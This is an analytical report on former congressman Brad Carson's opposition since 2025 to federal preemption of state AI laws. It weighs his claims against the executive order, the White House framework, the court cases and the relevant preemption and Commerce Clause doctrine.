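# Brad Carson's arguments against federal override of state AI laws since mid-2025

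## Brad Carson, state AI laws and the case for overriding them

Most AI-specific law in the United States is state law. State legislatures have enacted more than a hundred AI laws every year since 2024, while Congress has passed no comprehensive AI statute. President Trump, some members of Congress and much of the technology industry want federal law to override many of those state laws, which is called preemption. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from Trump's budget bill a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, which the House had already passed. According to the R Street Institute (2025), a think tank that favors preemption, senators had briefly considered a shorter pause with more exemptions, but that compromise failed. Supporters have repeatedly proposed preemption since then, and Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation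 (ARI), has opposed their proposals.

Carson is a Democrat who represented eastern Oklahoma in the House from 2001 to 2005 and lost a race for the Senate in 2004. He later served as General Counsel of the Army, Under Secretary of the Army and, from 2015, acting Under Secretary of Defense for Personnel and Readiness, according to his official biography, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Brad Carson*. He co-founded Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) while he was president of the University of Tulsa and left the university in May 2025 to run it full time, according to Roll Call's *Brad Carson’s latest role puts him in the fight over AI* (2026). That year he also founded Public First Action with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah. The group works alongside super PACs (committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections, independently of the candidates), and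 Carson leads the Democratic one. Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026) reports that the group's priorities include opposing preemption "without a strong federal standard", which leaves room for preemption that comes with one. The group said it had raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic (2026), a frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable AI models), said in July that its own gifts totaled $40 million, on terms that rule out using the money to influence elections. Carson therefore comments on the issue while also raising money and backing candidates on it, and a good deal of the money comes from an AI company that wants regulation.

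### How federal law displaces state law

Preemption rests on the Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the Constitution. The clause makes the Constitution, treaties and the federal statutes made under the Constitution the supreme law, which state judges must follow even when state law conflicts with it. A federal agency's regulation can also override state law if Congress gave the agency the power to issue it. An executive order directs federal agencies and can override state law only as far as a statute or the Constitution gives the president that power. A White House recommendation to Congress does not override state law.

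Congress can preempt state law expressly or by implication. In express preemption, Congress writes into the statute what states may not do. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, give the example of a 1978 statute that barred states from regulating airline "rates, routes, or services". If a statute has no such provision, a court may still find that federal regulation is so complete that it leaves states no room (field preemption), or that nobody can obey both laws or the state law obstructs Congress's purpose (conflict preemption).

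Whether a federal AI law overrides stricter state laws depends on its wording. Suppose a federal statute gives AI companies 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, and a state law gives them 24. If the federal rule is a floor, a national minimum that states may make stricter, both deadlines apply and companies must report to the state within 24 hours. If it is a ceiling, states may not set stricter rules, so the 24-hour deadline no longer applies and companies have 72 hours everywhere.

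If Congress never said which it meant, a company could not claim impossibility, because reporting within 24 hours obeys both laws. Its lawyers would have to persuade a court that Congress chose 72 hours on purpose, perhaps to give engineers time to work out what had happened, and that a shorter deadline defeats that purpose, and they might well lose.

A moratorium, by contrast, stops the state from enforcing its 24-hour rule for a set number of years and does not by itself replace it. If Congress passed the moratorium but never enacted the 72-hour rule, the company would have no deadline.

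That design has a constitutional problem. Fu and Phillips-Robins point out that the Supreme Court has held that Congress may not simply forbid states to legislate in a field; it must also create a federal scheme that regulates the private actors there. One way around this is to put conditions on federal funding. According to Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI* (2025), an early Senate version of the 2025 moratorium would have withheld federal broadband funds from states with offending laws.

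Real statutes often mix these devices. In 1967 Congress overrode state rules on vehicle pollution but let California alone apply for a waiver. For food labels, it set strict national rules that states could enforce but not change. Alan Butler, director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, proposed another mixture at a Washington panel in December 2026. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Butler wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and leave ordinary conflict preemption to settle direct clashes. Under that plan, the federal rule in the example would start at 24 hours, leaving little to preempt.

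### The state laws at stake

Supporters of preemption most often held up Colorado's AI Act of 2024 as a warning. According to Loeb & Loeb's *States Forging Ahead With New AI Laws Despite Federal Opposition* (2026), the law covers "high-risk" systems that help make decisions about jobs, housing, health care and insurance. As passed, it required developers to document their systems and assess them for bias, and it made them liable if they did not take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Fu and Phillips-Robins explain that the law was new in putting duties on the software maker before anyone had used the product. Courts usually find discrimination after it has happened and hold the employer or landlord responsible.

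Even Jared Polis, the governor who signed Colorado's AI law, warned of "a complex compliance regime" and asked Congress for a national approach. The legislature first moved the law's start date from February to June 30, 2026, and then greatly narrowed its scope, so the version debated in 2025 is no longer the law.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, addresses a different danger. It requires frontier developers to adopt safety frameworks, assess their models' most serious risks and report critical safety incidents to the state. New York enacted a similar law, the RAISE Act, on December 19, 2025. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) notes its 72-hour deadline for incident reports (the match with the invented federal rule above is a coincidence) and its penalties, which run into the millions for repeat violations. Illinois followed in 2026 with a law that also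 requires a yearly outside audit. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three as laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

These are a small share of all state AI laws. The Center on Technology Policy at New York University counted 107 state AI laws in 2024 and 159 in 2025. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026), by the center's director, reports 109 laws in 29 states by July 1, compared with 121 laws in 39 states by the same date in 2025. Brennen thinks federal pressure may have held some states back. The 2026 total will be higher than 109 because California, Illinois and other states have enacted more laws since July. *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026) says that nearly every state with a legislative session in 2026 had at least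 one AI bill.

Other trackers report different totals because they define "AI law" differently and stop counting on different dates. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) lists 136 for 2025. Orrick's spring 2026 tracker listed more than 200 laws in total.

Most of these laws have nothing to do with frontier models. In 2024, 22 states acted against AI-generated child abuse material or other nonconsensual sexual imagery, 17 dealt with AI in political advertising, and 16 set up bodies to study the subject. In 2026 the most common topic was companion chatbots, with new laws in eight states under full Republican control and six under full Democratic control. A moratorium broad enough to cover Colorado's and California's laws could easily cover these too, depending on its exemptions.

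### The case for one national rule

Supporters of preemption object to AI rules that differ from state to state. Trump called in November 2025 for "one Federal Standard", and David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, complained of fifty states "going in fifty different directions". The R Street Institute notes that states disagree on definitions, including what counts as "high-risk" or a "consequential decision" and who is a "developer" or a "deployer", so a company may have duties for a product in one state and none for the same product in a neighboring state.

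State rules can conflict. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, told the December 2026 panel that some laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting how they collect or keep the personal data that could verify them. The rules also change quickly. In 2025 Maine required businesses to tell customers when they were talking to an AI, and a year later it banned therapy chatbots. Engine, which advocates for start-ups, records both changes in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026).

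Start-ups are central to the argument because compliance is largely a fixed cost, and a firm with no lawyers has to read the same fifty statutes as a firm with a thousand. Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), a letter to Congress from a coalition of mostly free-market groups, warns of higher barriers to entry and fewer challengers to the big companies. Reason uses this point against people who want regulation to restrain Big Tech, and suggests they ask why Anthropic is calling for it. That question is awkward for Carson because Anthropic helps fund Public First Action.

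The best-known cost estimate comes from the Common Sense Institute, which estimated that Colorado's law could eliminate 40,000 jobs and reduce output by $7 billion by 2030. The estimate was for the original act, which the legislature later cut back. Because that act was unusually broad, the estimate is a poor guide to what a chatbot disclosure rule would cost.

Supporters of override also cite competition with China. The R Street Institute describes an "AI Cold War" in which the country whose systems spread first will also spread its values, which in China's case it takes to be censorship and control. American firms were on course to spend about $400 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, and on this view having many different state rules puts that investment at risk. Waldenberg, Gold and Duffy report in *Trump signs executive order blocking states from enforcing their own regulations* that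 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is among those who have argued that a patchwork of state laws could slow the United States in the AI race.

The constitutional argument for federal override is that a large state can end up governing people who cannot vote in its elections. A company that faces one strict rule and forty-nine lenient ones will often build a single product to the strict rule, because two versions cost more than one. California's market is too big to leave, so its legislature ends up making policy for people in Ohio. The R Street Institute calls this "the Sacramento effect" and looks to the founding for a remedy, since the framers replaced the Articles of Confederation partly because quarrelling states were ruining national commerce. Congress has acted on this concern before. Vermont passed a law in 2014 requiring labels on genetically modified food, and less than a month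 after it took effect, President Obama signed a weaker national standard that overrode it.

Supporters also deny that they want a lawless industry. In its letter, the coalition asks for temporary preemption while Congress writes a national framework. The R Street Institute would let states keep generally applicable laws, which cover everyone and weren't written for AI, such as those on deceptive practices and civil rights. "Preemption for its own sake is not really an objective," Schruers said at the panel, according to Keith's report. He said the industry cares about a harmonized national approach.

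The count of some 1,200 bills behind Sacks's remark overstates the patchwork, because most bills never become law. The Institute for Family Studies (2026), which disputes the administration's account, cites MultiState's figures for 2025, when states introduced 1,136 bills and enacted 136, or about one in eight. Those 136 laws can still conflict with one another. Fu and Phillips-Robins examined the laws themselves in September 2025 and found that the feared chaos had not arrived, since most states were regulating particular uses of AI in areas they had long governed.

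They also thought the case for a single federal rule was strongest for the development of large models, where a few companies bear huge fixed costs and sell much the same product everywhere. But the three state laws on this so far are broadly similar. The states disagree more sharply over chatbots, where Republican-backed bills tend to demand stricter age checks and more parental supervision. Those are child safety measures, an area where even the White House has said it does not want to push back on the states. A supporter of preemption can fairly reply that Congress should act before the laws on large models diverge. History partly supports this, as Fu and Phillips-Robins find that preemption has tended to come before conflicting laws become established, though after they start to multiply.

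### Attempts since the July 2025 vote

- **November 2025:** Trump urges Congress to put preemption into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill.
- **December 2025:** Lawmakers decline to add it.
- **December 11, 2025:** Trump signs Executive Order 14365, which directs federal agencies to act against state AI laws.
- **March 20, 2026:** The White House sends Congress a non-binding framework for AI legislation that includes preemption.
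- **June 4, 2026:** Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, release a draft bill with a three-year bar on state laws that target AI model development.

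## The defense bill and the executive order: political and legal objections

In November 2025 House Majority Leader Steve Scalise, a Louisiana Republican, tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill, the NDAA. Congress treats the bill as must-pass, so a measure attached to it can become law without a separate vote. Both chambers had already passed versions without AI preemption. According to MacKenzie's ARI press release, *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA*, Scalise released no text and no outline of which state laws he wanted to override or for how long. In the release, Eric Gastfriend, ARI's executive director, called the attempt "the worst kind of backroom politics".

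The following Monday, state lawmakers from both parties and 43 states wrote to Congress asking it to leave preemption out of the defense bill. ARI's announcement, MacKenzie's *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*, reports "over 290" signers, but its party breakdown (176 Democrats, 103 Republicans and one independent) totals 280. In early December Scalise announced that the bill would not include preemption.

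That week, in MacKenzie's *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*, Carson accused "industry players" of "making another rushed attempt to sneak preemption through Congress" and said Americans did not want "a rules-free zone for Big Tech". "Rushed" is hard to dispute. "Sneak" is about half right, because Scalise kept the wording private but Trump had publicly urged Congress to pass preemption in this bill. Nobody outside the negotiations could tell whether the proposal would have created a rules-free zone, and supporters could not show that it wouldn't. That is a good reason not to put an unpublished measure into a must-pass bill.

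### Do the public and both parties reject preemption?

Carson sees these defeats as a rejection of preemption itself. "There's a reason preemption couldn't make it through Congress," he said in MacKenzie's *President Signs Preemption Executive Order*, when Trump signed the order later that month. He said the reason was that preemption threatens safeguards for children, workers and consumers, which have "vocal public support".

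Neither of Carson's December statements cites a poll. Both rely on vocal opposition from the parents, unions, faith leaders, whistleblowers and state lawmakers who campaigned against preemption. During the fight over the July moratorium, ARI helped organize coalitions of more than 130 advocacy groups and 260 state legislators, and helped gather over 25,000 petitions from voters. The campaign was real, but it shows how strongly its participants felt, not how most voters feel. The 280 lawmakers who signed the November letter are under 4 percent of the country's roughly 7,400 state legislators. Even a poll would depend heavily on its wording, because a voter who has never heard of preemption might well dislike "a ban on state AI laws" and also like "one national standard".

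Carson has better evidence that the opposition crosses party lines. More than a third of the letter's signers were Republicans. According to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, 40 state attorneys general opposed the July moratorium. FedScoop's *Trump signs executive order curbing state regulation of AI* attributes the failure in Congress to disagreement among Republicans. Florida's Republican governor kept calling for state AI laws after Trump signed the order, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *President Trump's Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* (2025). The 99–1 Senate vote in July is weaker evidence than it looks, because even senators who had wanted a moratorium voted to remove it after their compromise collapsed.

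Support for preemption also crosses party lines. Jared Polis, Colorado's Democratic governor, backed the ten-year moratorium, and a Democrat co-wrote the preemption bill released in June 2026. In 2025 Congress rejected a long moratorium and a proposal it had barely seen. Carson can fairly say that neither party would rally behind those, but it doesn't follow that both parties reject every form of preemption.

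David Sacks defended the order at its signing, saying the administration would push back only on "the most onerous" state rules. "Kids safety we're going to protect," he said. NetChoice, a technology trade association that also supported the order, argued that the federal government is the proper regulator of interstate products such as AI tools.

### What the executive order does

The order Trump signed on December 11, 2025, does not itself cancel any state law. The law firm Ropes & Gray explains that companies must keep obeying state AI laws until a court strikes them down. The order's effect depends on what federal agencies do with the tasks it assigns them. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in the Federal Register, sets out those tasks in full.

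The Attorney General had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy of "minimally burdensome" regulation. The task force may argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is otherwise unlawful. The Attorney General announced the task force to Justice Department staff in a January 9, 2026, memo titled *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force*.

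The Commerce Department had 90 days, until March 11, 2026, to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws. At a minimum, the list must include laws that require AI models to "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution. Commerce may also refer laws on the list to the task force.

States on the list could lose federal money. The Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program pays to extend internet service, and some of its money is left over after the cost of building the networks. The order directs Commerce to make states with onerous AI laws ineligible for these "non-deployment" funds, as far as federal law allows. Other agencies must consider whether they can attach similar conditions to their own grants. A state that already has such a law might keep a grant by signing an agreement not to enforce the law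 while the grant lasts.

The executive order requires the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, must explain when a state law that makes companies change a model's truthful output conflicts with the federal ban on deception. Suppose an employer asks an AI system to pick the best job applicant, and the developer has adjusted the system to comply with a state anti-discrimination law. Gibson Dunn's lawyers read the order as treating the unadjusted answer as truthful and the adjustment as possibly deceptive.

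The order also exempts child safety, but the exemption is narrower than Sacks's promise. It limits only the preemption proposal that White House advisers must draft for Congress. The task force can still sue over a child safety law, and Commerce can still list one. The exemption was missing from a leaked draft, and Gibson Dunn credits its addition to pressure from Republican-controlled states such as Florida, which supports Carson's point about opposition in both parties.

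### Is the Commerce Clause theory "flimsy"?

Carson predicted that the order would "hit a brick wall in the courts" because it relied on a "flimsy and overly broad interpretation" of the Commerce Clause, "cooked up by venture capitalists over the last six months".

The Commerce Clause gives Congress the power to regulate trade among the states. Courts have long inferred from it that states may not discriminate against or unduly burden that trade, even where Congress has passed no law on the subject. This rule is called the dormant Commerce Clause. Courts usually strike down a state law that favors local businesses over out-of-state ones. They can also strike down a law that treats both alike if its burden on interstate trade is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.

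That balancing test comes from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes inside the state instead of at its plant just over the border in California. The grower would have had to build a new plant for about $200,000, and Arizona would have gained only a better reputation for its melons. The Supreme Court struck the order down.

*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) is less favorable to anyone challenging a state AI law. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very cramped conditions. Nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so farmers elsewhere would bear most of the cost, and they argued that California was effectively regulating the national industry. The Court rejected the challenge and held that effects outside a state do not by themselves make its law invalid. Still, six of the nine justices kept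 the *Pike* test, so a company can try to prove that a particular AI law's burden on interstate commerce far outweighs its local benefits.

Carson did not name the venture capitalists, but he probably meant Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI start-ups. Three months before the order, two of the firm's policy staff argued in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that Congress should govern the national AI market while states police harmful uses of AI within their borders (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025). In their view, Congress's failure to act does not entitle states to fill the gap with sweeping laws. The firm's *Who Regulates AI* adds that a state oversteps when it regulates how companies build models, because such rules can bind the whole industry.

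This argument is more careful than Carson's description suggests. It leaves states free to punish AI-enabled fraud, for instance, and it builds on a doctrine far older than six months, though applying that doctrine to AI is fairly new. It is also somewhat persuasive for laws that govern model development, because a company can't sensibly train a separate frontier model for California the way it can show a chatbot warning only to users in Maine.

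*Ross* weakens this argument, because the pig farmers in that case also found it costly to run separate operations for California, and they lost. Gibson Dunn's lawyers think a Commerce Clause challenge to the main state AI laws would probably fail, since those laws treat local and outside companies alike and the Court has rejected a similar theory about burdens on production in other states. The firm advises businesses that have to comply with these laws, so its lawyers had no obvious reason to understate the chances of overturning them.

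*Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, criticizes an older line of internet cases. In *American Libraries Association v. Pataki*, a federal court struck down a New York law on adult material online, largely because websites then had no good way to tell which visitors were in New York. Companies can now locate their users and change a product state by state. The Supreme Court took account of such changes in 2025, when it upheld a Texas age-verification law in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*. *Paxton* was a free speech case, so it doesn't settle the Commerce Clause question, but it weakens the claim that online companies cannot adapt to local rules. Ropes & Gray suggests that AI models may be even easier to restrict by location than ordinary web content. That is plausible for what a chatbot shows its users,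 but much less so for how a company trains the underlying model.

Andreessen Horowitz has itself complained, in *The Evidence Gap* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026), that judges almost never have the data to weigh a state law's costs against its benefits. This lack of data mostly hurts the companies that sue, because they have to show that the law's burden is clearly excessive.

Carson's doubts about the Commerce Clause theory have good legal support, even if his account of its origins is unfair. But he attacked only one of the order's legal grounds. The administration could lose every Commerce Clause argument and still use the order to threaten states through other lawsuits, grants and regulators.

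### Grants and regulators

The main objections to those other tools come from lawyers and advocacy groups rather than from Carson. On grants, Gibson Dunn argues that an agency must follow the conditions Congress set when it approved the money, and that Congress will often have said nothing about state AI laws. In a 2012 case about health care funding, the Supreme Court also barred the federal government from using grants to coerce states. The firm puts the leftover BEAD money at around $20 billion across all states and doubts that it would sway many of them, especially California. But a sum too small to sway California is also hard to call coercive, so the stronger objection to tying broadband money to state AI laws is that Congress has not approved that condition.

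The grant threat has also depended on a list of onerous state laws that Commerce was slow to produce. Seven weeks after the deadline, Commerce still had not published it, according to *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, by Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026) of the law firm Jenner & Block. The delay also held up the FCC, because under the order its 90 days to open a proceeding begin only when Commerce identifies those laws.

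A more serious problem is that the FCC may lack the power to preempt state AI laws. Its powers mainly concern telecommunications, such as phone service, and Gibson Dunn's lawyers think AI products will usually count as "information services", which the agency can regulate only incidentally. They add that the FCC cannot preempt state laws in areas it has no power to regulate.

The FTC went further on July 1, 2026, more than three months after its deadline, when it voted 2–0 to seek public comment on its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The statement warns that a company may deceive consumers if it steers an AI system away from what they reasonably expect, even to comply with a state law. The FTC names Colorado's revised AI law as an example and argues that federal law impliedly preempts such a state law to the extent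 that the two conflict.

The FTC accepts in its proposal that a company may be able to avoid deceiving anyone by truthfully explaining what its model aims to do. If that explanation is enough, the company can adjust its system as the state requires, tell its customers, and obey both state and federal law. This would largely remove the conflict on which the FTC's preemption theory depends.

The document's legal status is another weakness. The law firm Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* describes it as guidance rather than a rule, and Gibson Dunn had argued in December that an FTC policy statement could not preempt anything because it lacks the force of law. EPIC (2026) told the FTC that it had no authority to preempt state law and had not shown how complying with a state law deceives anyone. The digital rights group EFF (2026) objected on free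 speech grounds that the FTC would be judging which AI answers are accurate enough. The statement was still a proposal in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Even so, a company that fears an FTC investigation may hesitate to follow a state law long before any court rules on the dispute.

### What the courts have done so far

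Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, has brought the lawsuits that come closest to testing Carson's prediction. In December 2025 it sued to block AB 2013, a California law that requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. On March 5, 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that the judge found only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, and did not declare the law constitutional. The company appealed to the Ninth Circuit, and briefing is scheduled to run into July, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*.

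That is a setback for a challenge to a state AI law, but it has little bearing on Carson's reasoning. xAI's claims rested on the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, as IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* explains, not on the Commerce Clause.

A Minnesota case is even less help. In July 2026 xAI challenged a state ban on AI tools that "nudify" pictures of people, solely on First Amendment grounds. The Justice Department filed a statement in August that took no position on whether the judge should block the law, but argued that the ban went further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). The filing shows that the administration's interest in state laws extends to sexual imagery, a subject close to the child safety measures that Sacks had promised to leave alone. On September 4 the judge refused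 to block the ban, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue. He did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, and xAI appealed the same day.

xAI did raise the Commerce Clause when it sued over Colorado's AI Act on April 9, 2026, arguing among other things that the act regulated companies outside Colorado and burdened interstate commerce. The Justice Department asked to join the suit on April 24, but on different grounds. In its announcement, the Justice Department (2026) argued that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. It said that Colorado was pushing companies to discriminate by race and sex by making them prevent unintended disparities between groups, and that the act exempted some discrimination meant to increase diversity. Carson had called the Commerce Clause theory flimsy, and Cooper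 and colleagues note that the department's complaint did not mention the act's effects on interstate commerce.

Three days later a magistrate judge approved an agreement between xAI and the state. xAI would wait to seek an injunction until Colorado had finished writing rules for the act or its replacement. The state would not enforce the act or investigate violations until two weeks after a ruling on the injunction request, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked*.

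On May 14 Governor Polis signed the replacement. It drops the old rules for "high-risk" systems and focuses on transparency, record-keeping and consumer rights when automated tools help make important decisions (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). It is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. EPIC thinks the change may make some or all of xAI's claims moot. The suit was still pending in October, when the state was preparing for a hearing on its new rules (Mills, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, 2026).

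No judge had ruled on the Commerce Clause claim before Colorado rewrote the law, so the case did not test Carson's prediction about how judges would rule. The administration still got much of what it wanted without a ruling. The lawsuit may not have been the main reason, since legislators had already delayed the act and both Polis and the state's attorney general had criticized it. But Colorado agreed to hold off enforcement within days of the Justice Department entering the case and replaced the law within three weeks.

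## The White House framework: preemption without federal safety rules

When Trump signed the executive order, Carson also made an argument unrelated to the Commerce Clause. He said in MacKenzie's press release that the order attacked state safeguards "all without any replacement at the federal level". This became his main argument in 2026. He argued that AI products are already harming people, especially children, and that states have passed laws to limit the harm while Washington has no equivalent. If Congress overrides the state laws without replacing them, he argued, people lose the protection they have.

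Someone who would prefer a single national rule can accept Carson's argument, because it doesn't require states to be better regulators than Congress. It does depend on the absence of federal rules, so the White House could have answered it by proposing some. The executive order had told the president's advisers to draft a proposal for Congress, and they published it on March 20, 2026, as the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*.

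### What the White House asked Congress to do

The framework consists of three pages of recommendations. No bill came with it, and Axios' *Trump AI plan urges Congress to overrule states* (2026) predicted that anything like it would be "incredibly hard" for Congress to pass.

The White House wants Congress to override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". States could not regulate AI development, penalize developers for a third party's unlawful use of their models, or unduly burden people who use AI for something they could lawfully do without it. States would keep their generally applicable laws, their zoning powers over data centers and their rules for government use of AI. Jenner & Block's *Takeaways from the White House's Framework for Artificial Intelligence* notes that the framework falls short of complete preemption.

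The federal rules proposed by the White House mostly concern children. AI services that minors are likely to use would have to check users' ages, perhaps by asking a parent, and include features that reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm. Parents would get controls over privacy, screen time and content. But the White House says Congress should avoid "open-ended liability" that could lead to excessive litigation.

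The administration says it believes training AI on copyrighted works is legal, but it would let the courts decide. It asks Congress to make sure new data centers don't raise household electricity bills, and to speed up permits for developers that generate their own power. It opposes creating a federal rulemaking body for AI and would rely instead on existing agencies and industry-led standards. Companies could test products in "regulatory sandboxes", which relax some rules during a trial.

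### "Mad Max for the AI industry"

Carson responded the same day. "This is Mad Max for the AI industry," he said in MacKenzie's *White House Proposes Framework to Preempt State AI Laws*. He said the public wanted safeguards after the harm done by social media, but the framework gave technology companies "another chance" to "launch harmful products with no accountability". He was most disturbed that the White House wanted to ban state AI laws while also urging Congress not to create new "open-ended" liability for harm to children. He said this meant "open season on the American public" for the industry.

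The framework makes both recommendations, although the first covers only some state AI laws. "No accountability" is an overstatement, because states could still prosecute fraud that involves AI and injured people could still bring ordinary negligence claims. Congress could also create new liability with clear limits and still follow the White House's advice.

Carson made a fuller case two weeks later in *How the AI Framework Breaks Trump's Promise to Kids, Artists and Communities* (2026), which Tech Policy Press published on April 3. The title refers to the executive order's statement that a national framework would protect children, prevent censorship, respect copyrights and safeguard communities. Carson addresses all of these except censorship.

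### The duty of care

Carson first complains that the framework does not endorse the "duty of care" in the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), a bill that children's groups have promoted for four years. He calls the duty the bill's "legal heart". The US Senate's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2025) would require a platform to use reasonable care in designing any feature that encourages minors to spend more time on it, to prevent harms such as eating disorders, suicidal behavior, compulsive use and sexual exploitation. The duty would apply where a reasonable person would have foreseen the harm and would agree that the feature contributes to it.

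Suppose a video app's autoplay shows a 14-year-old one extreme dieting video after another. If the law requires only parental controls, the company complies by giving parents an off switch. Under a duty of care, a regulator can ask whether the company should have foreseen the problem and designed autoplay differently. Carson treats the omission of this duty as decisive, presumably because without it parents must do most of the work of protecting their children.

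He also reads the warning about "ambiguous standards" and "open-ended liability" as apparent opposition to the duty. This reading is plausible. Kraus (2026), in *White House AI Framework Proposes Industry-Friendly Legislation*, finds the warning vague enough to cover many child safety proposals and reports that NetChoice had already cited it against a Tennessee AI bill. Civil liberties groups also object to the duty on free speech grounds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2026).

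But KOSA is an odd comparison for an AI framework. The bill covers social media, online games, messaging apps and video streaming, and a chatbot that talks to one child at a time seems to fall largely outside it. Carson adds that platforms that neglect the duty "may be held liable for user harms", which seems to suggest that families could sue. In the 2025 text, however, the FTC enforces the duty. State attorneys general can sue only over other parts of the bill, and the enforcement section gives families no new right to sue. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft AI bill would have been a better comparison because, as Kraus notes, it would create a duty of care for chatbot developers.

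Carson also leaves out the framework's recommendation that AI services build in features against sexual exploitation and self-harm. This would be a federal requirement on companies, and it covers two of the harms he wants the duty of care to address. The Consumer Federation of America (2026), another critic of the framework, calls the standard "squishy", and a company might claim to meet it with little more than a crisis hotline number. That is a good reason to call the protection weak, but Carson does not tell readers that the White House proposed it.

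Congress has since split over whether to impose a duty of care. On June 29 the House passed a children's online safety package, the KIDS Act, without one. On August 5 a Senate committee unanimously approved a version of KOSA that includes one. The two chambers still had to settle their differences, according to Hagen (2026) in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*. For AI chatbots, however, the Senate package relies on privacy safeguards and "family accounts" that let parents manage a child's use, according to Birnbaum (2026) in *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*. Those measures are much closer to the White House's approach than to a duty of care.

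### Which child safety laws could states keep?

Carson's second complaint is that the framework would protect only "generally applicable laws protecting children" and let Congress override laws written specifically about AI. The White House words this exemption differently in two sections. The section on children uses the phrase Carson quotes and gives bans on child sexual abuse material as an example. The section on preemption protects "laws of general applicability", "including particular laws to protect children". "Particular laws" could include child safety laws written for AI, or could mean only general laws that happen to protect children.

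Kraus considers Carson's reading one possible interpretation. It is probably the better one, because "general" appears in both versions and the only example is a law that applies with or without AI. Carson's charge of a broken promise is strongest on child safety, because on his reading the White House also departed from Trump's order, which had told its advisers not to propose preempting lawful "State AI laws" on that subject.

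He overstates the result when he writes that the framework "effectively bans" state rules on models before release and treats every child safety law outside the exemption as forbidden. A state law might, for example, require a companion chatbot to show a crisis line when a teenager mentions suicide. The exemption would not protect this law, because it is specific to AI, but it isn't clearly a rule about development. Its survival would depend on whether its burden was "undue". Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* notes that this term has no settled meaning in preemption law, and that the White House does not ask courts to weigh a law's burden against its benefits, as they do under the *Pike* test. States could lose many such laws in court, but the framework doesn't ask Congress to ban them all.

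The House took a more protective approach in the KIDS Act. According to the Congressional Research Service, the bill overrides conflicting state laws but lets states give minors greater protection. House Republicans voted for this federal floor despite the White House framework.

### Training data and test flights

Carson's best example concerns training data, the material a model learns from. A developer might collect billions of images from the web, some of which show child abuse. State criminal law already bans such images, and the White House would leave that law in place even for images generated by AI. The state could therefore punish a user who shared an abusive image the model produced.

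A state might also want to prevent the model from learning from those images, and so require an inspection of the training data before release. That rule would specifically regulate how companies build AI. The White House says that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", with no exception for light burdens, so the rule would be barred even if the inspection cost little. As Carson says, the state could act against the sharing of the images but could not inspect the data beforehand.

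He is probably right, but the line between development and deployment is less clear than he suggests. Just Security shows how hard the two are to separate with a similar case, a required bias audit of training data before release. A legislature could try to word its inspection rule as a condition for offering the model to residents. A ban on possessing abuse images might also apply to a developer that kept them in its training data, although a state with no power to inspect would struggle to find out. The conflict already exists, since the Daily Herald reports that at least one state prohibits developing AI that encourages suicide or self-harm.

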